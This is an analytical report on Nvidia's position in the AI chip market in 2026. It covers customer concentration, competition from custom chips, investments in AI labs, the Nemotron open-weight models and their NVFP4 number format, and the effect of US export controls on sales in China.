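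Splitting sales by type of buyer avoids some of this trouble. In the quarter of the letter, hyperscalers accounted for 51 percent of Nvidia's revenue and 55 percent of its data center sales, down from 59 percent of data center sales a year earlier. In August, chief financial officer Colette Kress expected the other data center customers to drive most of the next quarter's growth, but hyperscalers did. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion in the quarter to October and the other group $47.5 billion. Hyperscalers' purchases rose by $11.4 billion from the previous quarter and the other group's by $7.2 billion, which raised the hyperscalers' share of data center sales to 56 percent. The boundary between the groups is somewhat arbitrary. In the quarter to July, Nvidia moved one company into the hyperscale group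 because its business model had changed.

### The competing chips

A company that designs a custom AI chip can leave out whatever its own models don't need. It usually hires a partner such as Broadcom to prepare the design for manufacturing, and pays manufacturing costs plus the partner's margin. It still has to write its own equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA software.

Google has used TPUs in its own data centers since 2015 and rents them to other companies. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of them. The deal was worth tens of billions of dollars and was to bring more than a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026. (AI companies measure large purchases by the electrical power the equipment draws.) In April 2026 Anthropic made a further agreement, with Google and Broadcom, for capacity from 2027, which Broadcom put at about 3.5 gigawatts.

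In October 2025 Amazon opened a cluster of nearly 500,000 of its own Trainium2 chips for Anthropic. In April 2026 Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. OpenAI has also agreed to use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom announced a chip designed by OpenAI, and planned to install 10 gigawatts of it between late 2026 and the end of 2029. On Nvidia's August 2026 earnings call (FactSet, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026), the Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya said that OpenAI had just presented the chip, Jalapeño, and had claimed that it beat Nvidia's Blackwell. He added that Anthropic was also designing a chip.

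| Lab | Nvidia | Google's TPU | Amazon's Trainium | Own chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 12 GW, existing and planned | No announced figure | About 2 GW | 10 GW |
| Anthropic | Up to 1 GW in the first commitment | Over 1 GW in 2026, about 3.5 GW from 2027 | Up to 5 GW | No announced figure |

OpenAI plans to get about as much computing capacity from Nvidia chips as from Trainium and its own chip combined. By contrast, Anthropic already uses TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia GPUs, and its announced commitments are mostly with Google and Amazon. These announcements date from different months, and the labs may slow or cancel some of their plans.

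Huang told Arya that many custom chips run only inference, and only for a single cloud or service, whereas customers can use Nvidia's systems for every stage of a model's life and in any cloud. The companies that make rival chips still buy from Nvidia. On the same call, Kress announced that Amazon would install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028, and Google Cloud was among the first to receive Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin.

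Estimates don't yet show Nvidia losing market share. The Daily Upside cited a June 2026 report by the technology news site The Information that put Nvidia's share of inference at 74 percent, up from 66 percent a year earlier. Custom chips ought to do best at inference, since a lab runs the same few models over and over, so the rise counts in Huang's favor. The Daily Upside put Nvidia's share of training at 90 percent "by most estimates" but didn't say whose estimates they were.

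Both figures deserve caution because market shares depend on what the estimator counts. The same article quoted a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the world would spend $23.3 billion on inference and $19.9 billion on training in 2026. Nvidia's data center business took in twice that total in a single quarter. Gartner must be measuring something much narrower than chip purchases, and a company's share of one market is weak evidence of its share of the other. TPUs that Google makes for itself are especially hard to count because nobody pays a market price for them.

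### Why a large buyer can bargain

Nvidia's gross margin is about 75 percent, so hardware it sells for $100 costs it about $25 to supply. A customer that can have equivalent chips made for between $25 and $100 has a reason to try, if it buys enough of them for the savings to cover the fixed cost of a chip program.

Let *B* be what the buyer would spend each year at Nvidia's prices, *c* the cost of equivalent chips of its own as a fraction of Nvidia's price, and *D* the yearly fixed cost of designing the chips and writing their software. The buyer's own chips cost *cB* + *D* a year, so they are cheaper whenever (1 − *c*)*B* > *D*. If Nvidia wants to keep the whole order, it must lower its price to a fraction *c* + *D*/*B* of the present one. With invented values of 0.6 for *c* and $1 billion for *D*:

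| Yearly spending at Nvidia's prices | Cost with own chips | Own chips relative to Nvidia's price |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $13 billion | 65% |
| $5 billion | $4 billion | 80% |
| $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | 100% |
| $2 million | Just over $1 billion | About 500 times |

A buyer with $20 billion to spend can ask Nvidia for a discount of up to 35 percent and threaten to leave. It doesn't have to leave, but it probably has to build some chips of its own to make the threat credible. Its demand must also be steady, because a new chip takes two years or more to design. A company that can't predict which models it will run by then, or how many users it will have, risks paying for a chip it no longer wants.

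A startup that runs an open model on $2 million of hardware can't threaten to replace Nvidia's chips with its own, and neither can ten thousand such startups unless they act together. Competition still helps them a little, because they can rent Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. But when they buy from Nvidia, or rent Nvidia chips from a cloud company, each pays the market price.

In 2026 large buyers seem to have won easier payment terms more often than lower prices. Nvidia reported that it gives some customers with strong credit between 90 days and a year to pay, and that five direct customers accounted for 70 percent of the money it was owed in July. Kress told investors that price increases would take effect at the start of fiscal 2028. Nvidia has more orders than chips, so it risks little by displeasing a customer, and the threat of custom chips will matter more once the shortage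 ends.

### If one customer moved a third of its orders

One direct customer accounted for 16 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2026, buying about $15.4 billion of products. If that customer is a single company buying for itself, and it moves a third of its orders to another chip, Nvidia would lose about $5.1 billion in sales each quarter.

Data center customers outside the hyperscale group spent $40.3 billion in that quarter and would have to spend 13 percent more to replace the lost orders. Their purchases had just grown by $8.1 billion in three months, and at that pace they would make up the difference in about two months.

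Nvidia would find it harder to replace lost sales if several large customers switched to their own chips at once. The three that made up 44 percent of sales in the half-year bought roughly $78 billion between them. If they cut their purchases by a third, smaller buyers would have to spend 36 percent more to make up the $26 billion. This would be even harder because some of those buyers are cloud companies that rent their GPUs to the same labs and hyperscalers. Replacing even the single customer's $5.1 billion a quarter with sales to independent firms would take about ten thousand startups, each spending $2 million a year.

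For now, Nvidia might not lose any sales. Its reported revenue plus its forecast for the last quarter comes to about $424 billion for fiscal 2027. Demand is set to double the following year while supply grows by only 70 percent, which would leave around $127 billion of demand unmet, six times the yearly value of the orders in the example. Customers often order more than they need during a shortage, so the real shortfall is probably smaller, but Nvidia would quickly find another buyer for a departing customer's chips.

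Nvidia's reason to cultivate small customers is therefore long-term. They could help protect its sales in years when chips are plentiful and its largest buyers have working alternatives.

### Nvidia's stakes in the closed labs

Nvidia has also invested in closed labs. In September 2025 it signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. That plan never became a binding contract in its original form. Instead, OpenAI announced a funding round in February 2026 that included $30 billion from Nvidia. Nvidia had also promised Anthropic up to $10 billion in November 2025. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* described an accompanying $30 billion compute pact between Anthropic, Microsoft's Azure cloud and Nvidia. Anthropic's February 2026 funding round included part of the money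 Nvidia had promised. In late July 2026, days after Huang's post, Nvidia invested $5 billion in Safe Superintelligence, the company run by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever.

By August 2026, Kress said, Nvidia had invested "nearly $50 billion in the frontier AI labs". The $30 billion for OpenAI, the $5 billion for Safe Superintelligence and the full $10 billion promised to Anthropic add up to $45 billion. Kress's total would be consistent with Nvidia having paid most of that, but Nvidia has also backed other labs and doesn't publish a breakdown by company, so it is unclear how much it has actually paid OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, Nvidia valued all its equity investments, including stakes in cloud companies and suppliers, at $99 billion. It had promised another $25 billion to AI labs, infrastructure financiers and other private firms, with $18 billion of that due by January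 2027.

Nvidia also supports labs with its credit. In August 2026 it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of OpenAI's lease and power payments at a data center campus in Ohio with 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment. Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults, and the guarantees lapse if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. In return, the campus will host only Nvidia's systems, with limited exceptions, under 20-year leases. OpenAI is developing its own chip, which can hardly compete at this site under those terms. The deal may be the clearest example of a large customer using its bargaining power to get concessions from Nvidia other than a lower list price.

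Investors have noticed that some of the money Nvidia invests in AI labs returns to it, since labs spend much of what they raise on computing. Thurrott's *Nvidia Revenues Jump 106 Percent to $96.2 Billion* reported that Morgan Stanley called Nvidia's business "balance sheet-as-a-service". Kress acknowledged the charge of circular financing, but replied that the labs' demand was real and that other customers could use the same hardware if a lab failed.

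### What Nvidia could lose if open models won

Axios noted that a shift to open models would make AI more like a commodity, which could reduce the profit margins of OpenAI and Anthropic, two labs that Nvidia has financed. On the August call, a UBS analyst told Huang that many investors saw open models as bad for some of Nvidia's biggest sources of demand.

The shares are a fairly small part of this risk. If every lab it had invested in became worthless, Nvidia would lose a little under $50 billion at cost, less than its operating income for the quarter to July. The labs' orders are worth far more. Kress expected the labs that Nvidia supports with its balance sheet to contribute about a quarter of its business in fiscal 2028. With growth of 70 percent, that would be around $180 billion in one year. Kress put revenue per gigawatt at $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin.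 At those rates, OpenAI's 12 gigawatts alone correspond to $300 billion to $480 billion of equipment over several years.

Huang said in Nvidia's August results that a single lab had been "driving the buildout" a year earlier, and that several labs and a "thriving open-model ecosystem" were now driving it together. A supplier in his position would want this. Nvidia gains from open models as long as they add buyers, but it could lose if they took so much revenue from closed labs that the labs canceled orders faster than anybody else placed them. That risk depends on whether cheaper models raise total demand for computing, and the price data from 2025 and 2026 don't show whether they do.

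Weaker closed labs might also be good for Nvidia. The Daily Upside pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can't spend revenue they lose to open models on their own chips. This argument has some force for OpenAI and Anthropic, though a lab short of money would also cut its Nvidia orders and have more reason to look for cheaper hardware. It has little force for Google and Amazon, which can pay for TPUs and Trainium out of advertising, retail and the rest of their cloud business, whatever happens to chatbot prices.

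### Open-model users as Nvidia's main customers

Four days after Huang's post, Fortune's Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suggested that as OpenAI and Anthropic reduce their dependence on Nvidia, "open source models could become Huang's main customers over time". The actual buyers would be the companies that run these models, many of which belong to the half of Nvidia's data center business whose customers have no interest in custom chips. Huang said on the August call that this half was doubling every year and would probably become larger than the cloud business. He also said open models were foundational to almost every AI startup and large company, because these companies need models they can adapt with their own data.

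Small cloud companies usually need one big tenant with a long contract before a bank will lend to them, and that tenant is often a lab or a hyperscaler. In 2026 Nvidia began promising some of these companies that it would pay for part of their capacity if nobody else did, in exchange for a share of their rental income. The promises totaled $36 billion by July. They let a cloud company rent to many startups instead of one lab, which spreads the final demand for Nvidia's chips over more users. But some of the independent buyers that are supposed to reduce Nvidia's dependence on the labs now depend on Nvidia's guarantee.

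The objection to Forlini's view is that open models don't have to run on Nvidia chips. Amazon and Google rent out both open and closed models, and both have their own hardware to run them on. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said that Trainium handles most of the use of Bedrock, Amazon's service for accessing AI models, though much of that use is probably Claude. A bank that picks Llama on Bedrock leaves the choice of chip to Amazon. Since vLLM supports both TPUs and Trainium, hyperscalers can also adopt a new open model without writing all the software themselves. Nvidia acknowledged this risk in its filing for the quarter in which Huang published the letter, writing that open models promote the use of its products but "could reduce demand for our offerings" if customers mostly run them on competitors' platforms.

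How much the objection matters depends on where people run open models. Nvidia is strong when companies buy their own servers or rent from a specialized cloud, and more exposed to competition when they buy tokens from Amazon or Google. No public figures show how open-model use is split between these options. Huang's statement that nearly all open models run on Nvidia is as much about whether the models can run on its chips as about whether people actually run them there.

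Open-model users are also a long way from becoming Nvidia's main customers. Kress expected all the specialized clouds that use Nvidia hardware to reach 8 gigawatts by the end of 2026, up from about 3 a year earlier, and they rent part of that to closed labs and hyperscalers. OpenAI's existing and planned Nvidia capacity is 12 gigawatts. Even on OpenRouter, open models accounted for only about 15 percent of spending in April 2026. But open-model users don't need to overtake the labs to be useful to Nvidia. If they can buy a few billion dollars of chips each quarter at full price, a large customer that threatens to leave has less bargaining power.

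## 2024 to June 2026: Nvidia builds and gives away its own models

Companies that run open models can become a larger part of Nvidia's business only if somebody keeps publishing good ones. For years Nvidia mostly left that to others, above all Meta. In January 2026 Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, interviewed Nvidia vice president Bryan Catanzaro for Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*. Lambert said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had made an excellent case for open models and then changed his mind. By then Catanzaro and two other vice presidents were leading more than 500 technical staff working on Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open-weight language models.

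### From small models to Nemotron 3 Ultra

Nvidia's work on language models goes back to 2021, according to Big Technology, and the Nemotron name appeared on a public release in November 2023. The main steps since then, mostly from a timeline by Interconnects, were:

| Release | Model | Parameters (active per token) | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Nemotron-3 8B | 8 billion | First release, aimed at companies |
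| February 2024 | Nemotron-4 15B | 15 billion | Trained on many languages |
| June 2024 | Nemotron-4 340B | 340 billion | Published method for making synthetic training data |
| October 2024 | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 70 billion | Further training of Meta's Llama |
| March–June 2025 | Nemotron-H | Up to 56 billion | New architecture for faster inference |
| December 2025 | Nemotron 3 Nano | 31.6 billion (3.2 billion) | Only part of the model works on each token |
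| March 2026 | Nemotron 3 Super | 120.6 billion (12.7 billion) | Trained mostly in four-bit numbers |
| June 2026 | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion (55 billion) | Largest so far |

The early models came from groups that barely coordinated. Catanzaro told Lambert that one team would have a model and another a dataset, that teams sometimes ignored each other's work in their papers, and that every separate effort needed its own GPUs. He said it took Nvidia a while to see that Nemotron was "better together".

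The Nemotron 3 models need little computing power for their size. In an ordinary language model, attention layers compare each new token with all the earlier ones, which takes more memory as the text gets longer. Nemotron 3 replaces most of these layers with Mamba layers, which keep a summary of fixed size. It retains a few attention layers to connect details that are far apart in the text. The models also use "mixture of experts" layers. In Ultra, each of these contains 512 small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to 22 of them, so each token uses only a tenth of the model. A small extra component drafts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them in a single pass. With seven drafted tokens at a time, Ultra advanced by about 4.6 tokens per check in Nvidia's tests.

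Nvidia releases much more than the weights. The technical report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (Nvidia, June 4, 2026) lists an unfinished base model, the finished model in 16-bit and four-bit versions, and the model that graded answers during training. Nvidia also published the training recipe, the practice environments for agents, and datasets that include 173 billion tokens of code. All of this is on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site that Nvidia agreed to buy later in 2026. Lambert noted that very few organizations publish the text they train on, because of the legal risk. Ultra is released under OpenMDW 1.1, a permissive Linux Foundation license that lets companies modify a model and sell products based on it (Nvidia 2026).

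Other developers build on these releases. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of Nemotron 3 Super adapted for Welsh and British use. The model was trained further on Welsh legislation, debates of the Welsh parliament, 20,000 chats in Welsh and 15,000 examples from Nvidia's published data.

### How good the models are

Ultra's closest competitors are Chinese. These scores come from another edition of the technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), for which Nvidia ran all the models itself under the same settings:

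| Test | Nemotron 3 Ultra | GLM-5.1 | Kimi K2.6 | Qwen3.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 56.4 | 59.3 | 67.2 | 49.9 | 54.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 70.7 | 76.2 | 75.7 | 73.6 | 73.5 |
| GDPVal (professional work) | 46.7 | 54.7 | 50.4 | 34.6 | 50.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 26.7 | 27.2 | 34.8 | 28.5 | 32.2 |
| Informatics olympiad 2025, out of 600 | 570.0 | 456.5 | 585.0 | 441.3 | Not given |
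| OmniScience, avoiding false answers | 78.7 | 66.8 | 67.1 | 7.4 | 2.8 |

Ultra is very good at competitive programming and at declining to answer when it lacks the answer. It is weaker on broad knowledge, and it scores lowest of the five at fixing software. That last result is shaky, because in the June 4 edition Ultra scored 71.9 on the same test, ahead of Kimi (69.5) and Qwen (69.9).

Nvidia's models compare better with other American open models, mainly because there were few of them. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports accuracy equal to or better than that of gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI had released seven months before Super. DeepLearning.AI's *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* ranked Ultra among the best-performing models from any American developer and among the most open from anywhere, but said its performance was "not in the top tier".

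Nvidia's main claim for Ultra is speed. On a task with a short prompt and a very long answer, Nvidia measured 5.9 times as many tokens per second per GPU as for GLM-5.1, 4.8 times as many as for Kimi K2.6, and 1.6 times as many as for Qwen3.5, even though Ultra uses more parameters per token than any of the three. But Nvidia ran Ultra on TensorRT-LLM, its own inference engine, and the Chinese models on the open-source vLLM, so part of the gap may come from the software. Part of the speed advantage Nvidia reported for Super may come from differences in number format. Super was up to 7.5 times as fast as a Qwen model of similar size that Nvidia ran with 16-bit numbers, but only up to 2.2 times as fast as gpt-oss, which Nvidia ran with four-bit weights.

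Some of Nemotron's skill also comes from Chinese models. Nvidia had DeepSeek V4 Pro generate solutions to about 95,000 mathematics problems, used gpt-oss-120B to check them, and kept roughly 545,000 correct solutions as training examples. Qwen models wrote or cleaned many of the legal texts, and a MiniMax model supplied examples of web searches. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and here it only partly worked. A specialist version of Ultra trained on DeepSeek's solutions scored 32.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, close to DeepSeek's 34.5, but most of the gain disappeared when Nvidia merged its specialists into one model.

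### What the $26 billion covers

In March 2026 WIRED found in a financial filing that Nvidia would spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models. Nvidia executives confirmed the plan in interviews with the magazine, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*. The article described the plan as a response to Chinese open models and a way to keep developers on Nvidia's hardware.

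The sum matches the $26 billion of "multi-year cloud service agreement commitments" that Nvidia disclosed in a note in its filing for the quarter to October 2025. This is money Nvidia has promised to cloud companies for the use of their data centers. It was to pay $1 billion in the last quarter of fiscal 2026, $6 billion in each of the next two fiscal years, $5 billion in fiscal 2029, $4 billion in fiscal 2030, and $4 billion from fiscal 2031 onward. Nvidia expected to use the capacity for research and development and for DGX Cloud, its cloud computing service. It didn't mention open models in the note. Nvidia added that the cloud companies may cut some of the capacity or sell it to others, which would reduce what Nvidia owes.

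If this is WIRED's figure, as the amount and the period suggest, it is a poor measure of spending on Nemotron. It includes chip research and capacity for Nvidia's customers, and leaves out the salaries of 500 people and any training on machines that Nvidia owns. The commitments also change quickly. They were $12.6 billion one quarter earlier, according to the *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Results*, and GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* put them at $29 billion in July 2026. The executives confirmed that Nvidia means to spend heavily on open models, but the amount is not public.

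Even the whole $6 billion due in fiscal 2027 is only about 1.4 percent of the revenue Nvidia expects that year. If each added dollar of sales brings in 70 cents of operating income, Nvidia would recover that money if the models raised its sales by $8.6 billion, or 2 percent.

### The Nemotron Coalition

At its GTC conference on March 16, 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced that eight companies would help to develop an open model with it:

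| Member | Business | Expected contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | French AI lab | Develops the base model with Nvidia |
| Black Forest Labs | Image models | Skills with images and video |
| Cursor | AI tool for programmers | Performance requirements and test data from real use |
| LangChain | Software for building agents | Reliable tool use and long tasks |
| Perplexity | AI search | Experience with fast, widely used AI systems |
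| Reflection AI | American lab for open models | Work on dependable open systems |
| Sarvam | Indian AI lab | Indian languages and voice |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Lab led by Mira Murati, formerly of OpenAI | Collaboration on data |

Mistral and Nvidia are to train the base model on DGX Cloud, the other members will help refine and test it, and Nvidia will build its Nemotron 4 family on the result. DGX Cloud uses Nvidia's chips and software, so many small design choices will suit Nvidia's hardware, as they did in the DeepSeek model that fitted the Hopper chips, before anyone else has seen the weights.

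The members get computing power and a free base for their own products. The coalition also helps Nvidia by turning labs that might have complained about a competing model into partners. Nvidia had already invested in several of them, including Mistral, Perplexity and Reflection AI. It is unclear how much the members have committed to. The announcement didn't specify any sums, amount of computing or release date, and said only that members "may contribute" their expertise.

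### How the models suit Nvidia's chips

The clearest link between Nemotron and Nvidia's hardware is NVFP4, a number format that Nvidia's Blackwell chips process directly. Most AI models store each weight in 16 bits. NVFP4 uses four bits, which allow only the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with a plus or minus sign. Because these values are so coarse, the format divides the weights into blocks of 16 and gives each block its own scale factor. If the largest weight in a block is 0.12, the scale factor is 0.02, because 6 × 0.02 = 0.12. A weight of 0.041 in that block is stored as 2 and read back as 2 × 0.02 = 0.04. Each block's scale factor takes eight bits, or half a bit per weight, and one more scale factor applies to the whole table of weights.

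AMD's MI355X handles a related format, MXFP4, in which 32 weights share a scale that must be a power of two. This makes the rounding coarser than in NVFP4. Software has to convert NVFP4 weights before a chip built for MXFP4 can use them.

Nvidia trained Super and Ultra mostly in NVFP4 from the start, rather than only compressing the finished models. The training used kernels from its open-source Transformer Engine that call the closed cuBLAS library. For release, Nvidia kept the more sensitive parts of Ultra at higher precision, which gave an average of 5.03 bits per weight and a total of about 350 gigabytes. The 16-bit version takes up 1.1 terabytes, too much to fit comfortably on a single machine of the kind Nvidia used for compression.

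Some design choices don't tie the models to Nvidia. *Nemotron 3 Super* describes LatentMoE, a new type of expert layer based on a study of where the hardware loses time. When a few users want quick answers, the chip spends most of its time reading the experts' weights from memory. When many users share a large system, the time goes into sending tokens between chips. LatentMoE shrinks each token's data to a quarter of its size before sending it to the experts, which reduces both delays, and uses the time saved for more experts. AMD's and Google's chips have the same two bottlenecks, so owners of those chips could benefit too.

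Nvidia's reports give speeds only for its own GPUs, so it is hard to say how well Nemotron runs on those chips. Nothing in the 16-bit files requires an Nvidia chip. A server with eight MI355X chips has about 2.3 terabytes of memory, which is enough for Ultra, but to run it well the server's software would need good kernels for the Mamba and expert layers. With the 16-bit files, the chips would also have to read about three times as many bits per weight as a Blackwell system does with the four-bit version. An AMD user could convert the weights to MXFP4 but would then have to test whether the model still answers as well, whereas Nvidia's customers get a version that Nvidia has already compressed and tested.

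### What Nvidia learns from training models

Catanzaro told Lambert that Nemotron's first purpose is to help Nvidia decide which chips to build. A new chip takes years, and its designers have to guess which number formats and model designs people will use when it ships. Catanzaro said customers can't tell Nvidia everything they know because they spent a lot to learn it and keep it secret. He thinks too few people use the circuits Nvidia has included in its GPUs since 2020 to speed up networks in which many weights are zero. Kari Briski, whose team runs the Nemotron effort, told Big Technology that training and running large models also guides the design of storage and networking.

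The work on Ultra produced several results of this kind. Nvidia copied the partly trained model at three points, continued training the copies with 16-bit numbers, and found that their training error differed from the four-bit run's by less than 0.4 percent on average. That is a good reason to give four-bit arithmetic more room on future chips. Other attempts to save bits failed. Training broke down after about 8 trillion tokens because one layer was adding up its corrections in 16 bits instead of 32, and it recovered when the team switched back. A second breakdown at around 16 trillion tokens was never fully explained, and Nvidia shortened the training run to 20 trillion. Tests on Super showed that the Mamba layers' memory tolerates eight-bit integers better than eight-bit floating-point numbers, which is also useful for chip design.

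All this gives Nvidia a reason to train models, but not to give them away. It could learn nearly as much from models it kept private, as Google does when it develops Gemini and the TPU together.

### Making a complement cheap

Catanzaro gave a separate reason for releasing the models. The more people build with AI, he said, the more Nvidia can sell, and "the model is not the thing that runs our business, it's the systems". He denied that Nvidia publishes models out of charity and called Nemotron a "business decision". Nvidia likewise wrote in its February 2026 annual report that it had sped up the release of its open models "in support of market development".

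Economists call two products complements if people use them together, as with printers and ink, so that a lower price for one raises demand for the other. In *Strategy Letter V* (2002), the programmer and essayist Joel Spolsky wrote, "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." Commoditizing a product means making it so interchangeable that sellers can compete only on price. His best-known example is Microsoft, which licensed its operating system to any PC maker. The PC makers drove each other's prices down, people bought more PCs, and Microsoft sold a copy of its software with most of them. Nvidia sells chips, and AI models are a complement to those chips.

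Nvidia could gain when customers switch to free models. Suppose a customer spends $100 on a closed lab's service. The lab pays $40 for the computing that answers the customer's requests and keeps $60 as its margin. If the customer moves to a free model at a hosting firm, and competition limits the host's share to $20, the other $80 goes to computing. Spending on computing doubles, although the customer's budget hasn't changed.

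### Closed labs also spend their margin on chips

The most serious problem for the complement argument is that closed labs use much of their margin, the $60 in the example, to train the next model. Suppose the lab spends half of that margin on computing for training. Suppose also that customers spend $87 instead of $100 when prices fall, as they would if the price halved and the elasticity were 0.8.

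| Of the customer's original $100 | Closed service | Free model, same budget | Free model, smaller budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for the customer's requests | $40 | $80 | $70 |
| Computing for training, paid from the lab's margin | $30 | $0 | $0 |
| All computing | $70 | $80 | $70 |
| Everything else | $30 | $20 | $17 |
| Total spent | $100 | $100 | $87 |

With the smaller budget, the chip industry gains nothing from the free model. If the lab spent its entire margin on training, the full $100 would go to computing under the closed model, and the industry would lose money from a switch to the free one. Real labs can spend more than their margin, because investors lend and give them money in the hope of future profits. OpenAI has ordered far more computing than its current customers could pay for. A dollar of expected margin that it loses to free models might therefore cost chipmakers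 more than a dollar.

Free models also have to be trained, but Nvidia's own spending is too small to replace the revenue it could lose from the labs it supports. Nvidia owes $6 billion under its cloud agreements in fiscal 2027, about a thirtieth of the roughly $180 billion it may get from those labs in fiscal 2028.

Nvidia's best answer to the objection is that it doesn't sell all the world's AI chips. If the lab gets half of its computing from Nvidia hardware and the hosting firm gets 90 percent, $63 of the computing in the last column would run on Nvidia's chips, compared with $35 under the closed service. The complement argument is therefore fairly strong for customers who leave Google or Anthropic, which rely heavily on TPUs and Trainium. It is weak for customers who leave OpenAI, and weakest at the Ohio campus, where nearly all the hardware must come from Nvidia.

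Spolsky's essay also criticized Sun Microsystems, which made its money from computers, for promoting Java, a programming language whose programs run on any maker's machine. Sun was helping to turn its own product into a commodity. An open model that runs equally well on AMD's chips could do the same to Nvidia's. But Lambert told Catanzaro that Nvidia was the only kind of company with an obvious business model for open models, because it needs research to happen on CUDA. Catanzaro replied that Nvidia wasn't trying to prevent competition, though he said it was "very self-interested in staying engaged with the community". NVFP4 and the ready-made kernels make Nvidia less likely to repeat Sun's mistake, since they let it give away the model and still offer the easiest place to run it.

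### Competing with customers

The host of Nvidia's podcast asked Catanzaro why the company trains models when it already works with nearly every major model builder. A startup that adopts Nemotron may stop paying for one of OpenAI's or Google's cheaper models, and both companies are among Nvidia's largest customers. During a chip shortage, Nvidia trains Nemotron on GPUs that a customer might have wanted. And a lab that discusses its plans with Nvidia's chip designers may worry that the Nemotron team will learn of them, which would worsen the secrecy Catanzaro described.

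So far the conflict looks mild. Ultra is no threat to the best closed models, and Catanzaro was careful to praise them in the interview, saying closed approaches were "doing pretty well" while open development "could use some more energy". A model that trails the leaders but is free to download suits Nvidia, because it appeals to customers who would otherwise buy little AI and leaves the labs their most profitable business. Nvidia may not have planned it this way, and may simply have been unable to train a better model.

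The conflict would grow if Nvidia could no longer publish weights. It would keep what it learns about chip design, but it could offer Nemotron only as a hosted service. It would then sell access to a closed model, as OpenAI does, and rent out the computing to run it, as Amazon does. Publishing the datasets and recipes might stay legal, but few of the startups that Nvidia wants as customers could afford to train a model from them.

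The risk to Nvidia's investment from a law restricting open models would depend on which models the law covered. By a common rule of thumb of six arithmetic operations per active parameter per training token, Ultra's main training run took 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶, about fifteen times as many. A restriction on open weights with the same threshold wouldn't have covered any Nemotron model released by June 2026, though it might cover a later, larger one. A ban on Chinese open models would remove Nemotron's strongest free competitors from the American market, but it could also deprive Nvidia of the DeepSeek and Qwen models it used to make Nemotron's training data.

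## 2022 to 2026: export controls and Chinese open models on Nvidia chips

Chinese labs publish most of the strongest open models, and since 2022 American export controls have kept Nvidia from selling those labs its best chips. The controls have eliminated almost all of Nvidia's sales of AI chips into China, but they have had much less effect on demand from companies elsewhere that download Chinese models and need hardware to run them.

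### What the controls did to Nvidia's sales in China

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first of these export controls on October 7, 2022, covering advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking machines. After each version of the rules, Nvidia made a weaker chip that stayed within the limits. DeepSeek trained V3 on one of these, the H800. BIS barred its export to China when it revised the rules in 2023, and Nvidia replaced it with the much slower H20.

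In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license too. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use, according to the *Management's Discussion and Analysis* in its fiscal 2026 annual report. It sold no H20s to customers based in China in the quarter to July 2025, though an unnamed buyer elsewhere bought about $650 million of them (Nvidia, 2025). The government granted licenses that August, and President Trump said Nvidia would give it 15 percent of the revenue. The licensed sales came to about $60 million.

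The next attempt involved the H200, a much faster chip. In a January 15 rule in the Federal Register (2026), BIS replaced its presumption of denial for this class of chip with case-by-case review. An exporter must have an independent American lab test the chips, and may ship to China no more than half as many as it has sold for use in the United States. It must also certify that the exports won't delay any American customer's order for advanced chips, which is difficult for Nvidia to promise because it has more orders than it can fill. Because the testing takes place in the United States, the chips also incur a 25 percent import tariff, which Nvidia has been unable to pass on. If customs valued the chips at their sale price, and they cost Nvidia $25 to make per $100 of sales, the tariff would cut Nvidia's gross profit on that $100 from $75 to $50.

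Then Beijing restricted the purchases. In its filing for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia reported a further charge of $0.4 billion and said it had shipped only a fraction of the H200s its licenses allowed. These shipments made up less than 1 percent of data center revenue, or under $0.9 billion. In its August and November 2026 forecasts, Nvidia assumed no revenue from data center computing in China.

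Nvidia's total revenue from Chinese customers has held up better:

| Period | Revenue from customers with headquarters in China or Hong Kong | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| Fiscal 2025 | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| Fiscal 2026 | $19.7 billion | 9% |
| Half-year to July 2026 | $12.4 billion | 7% |

The loss of H20 sales shows clearly in fiscal 2026, when revenue from these customers fell from $9.7 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $4.0 billion in the next. It had recovered to $7.9 billion by the quarter ending in July 2026, even though Nvidia was shipping hardly any AI chips to China. These customers may take delivery elsewhere. Some of the $7.9 billion came from gaming cards and products for PCs and cars, but Nvidia sold only $7.2 billion of such products worldwide that quarter, so the Chinese figure very probably includes data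 center equipment as well. That equipment could be networking gear that the controls don't cover, or servers that a Chinese manufacturer built for buyers abroad.

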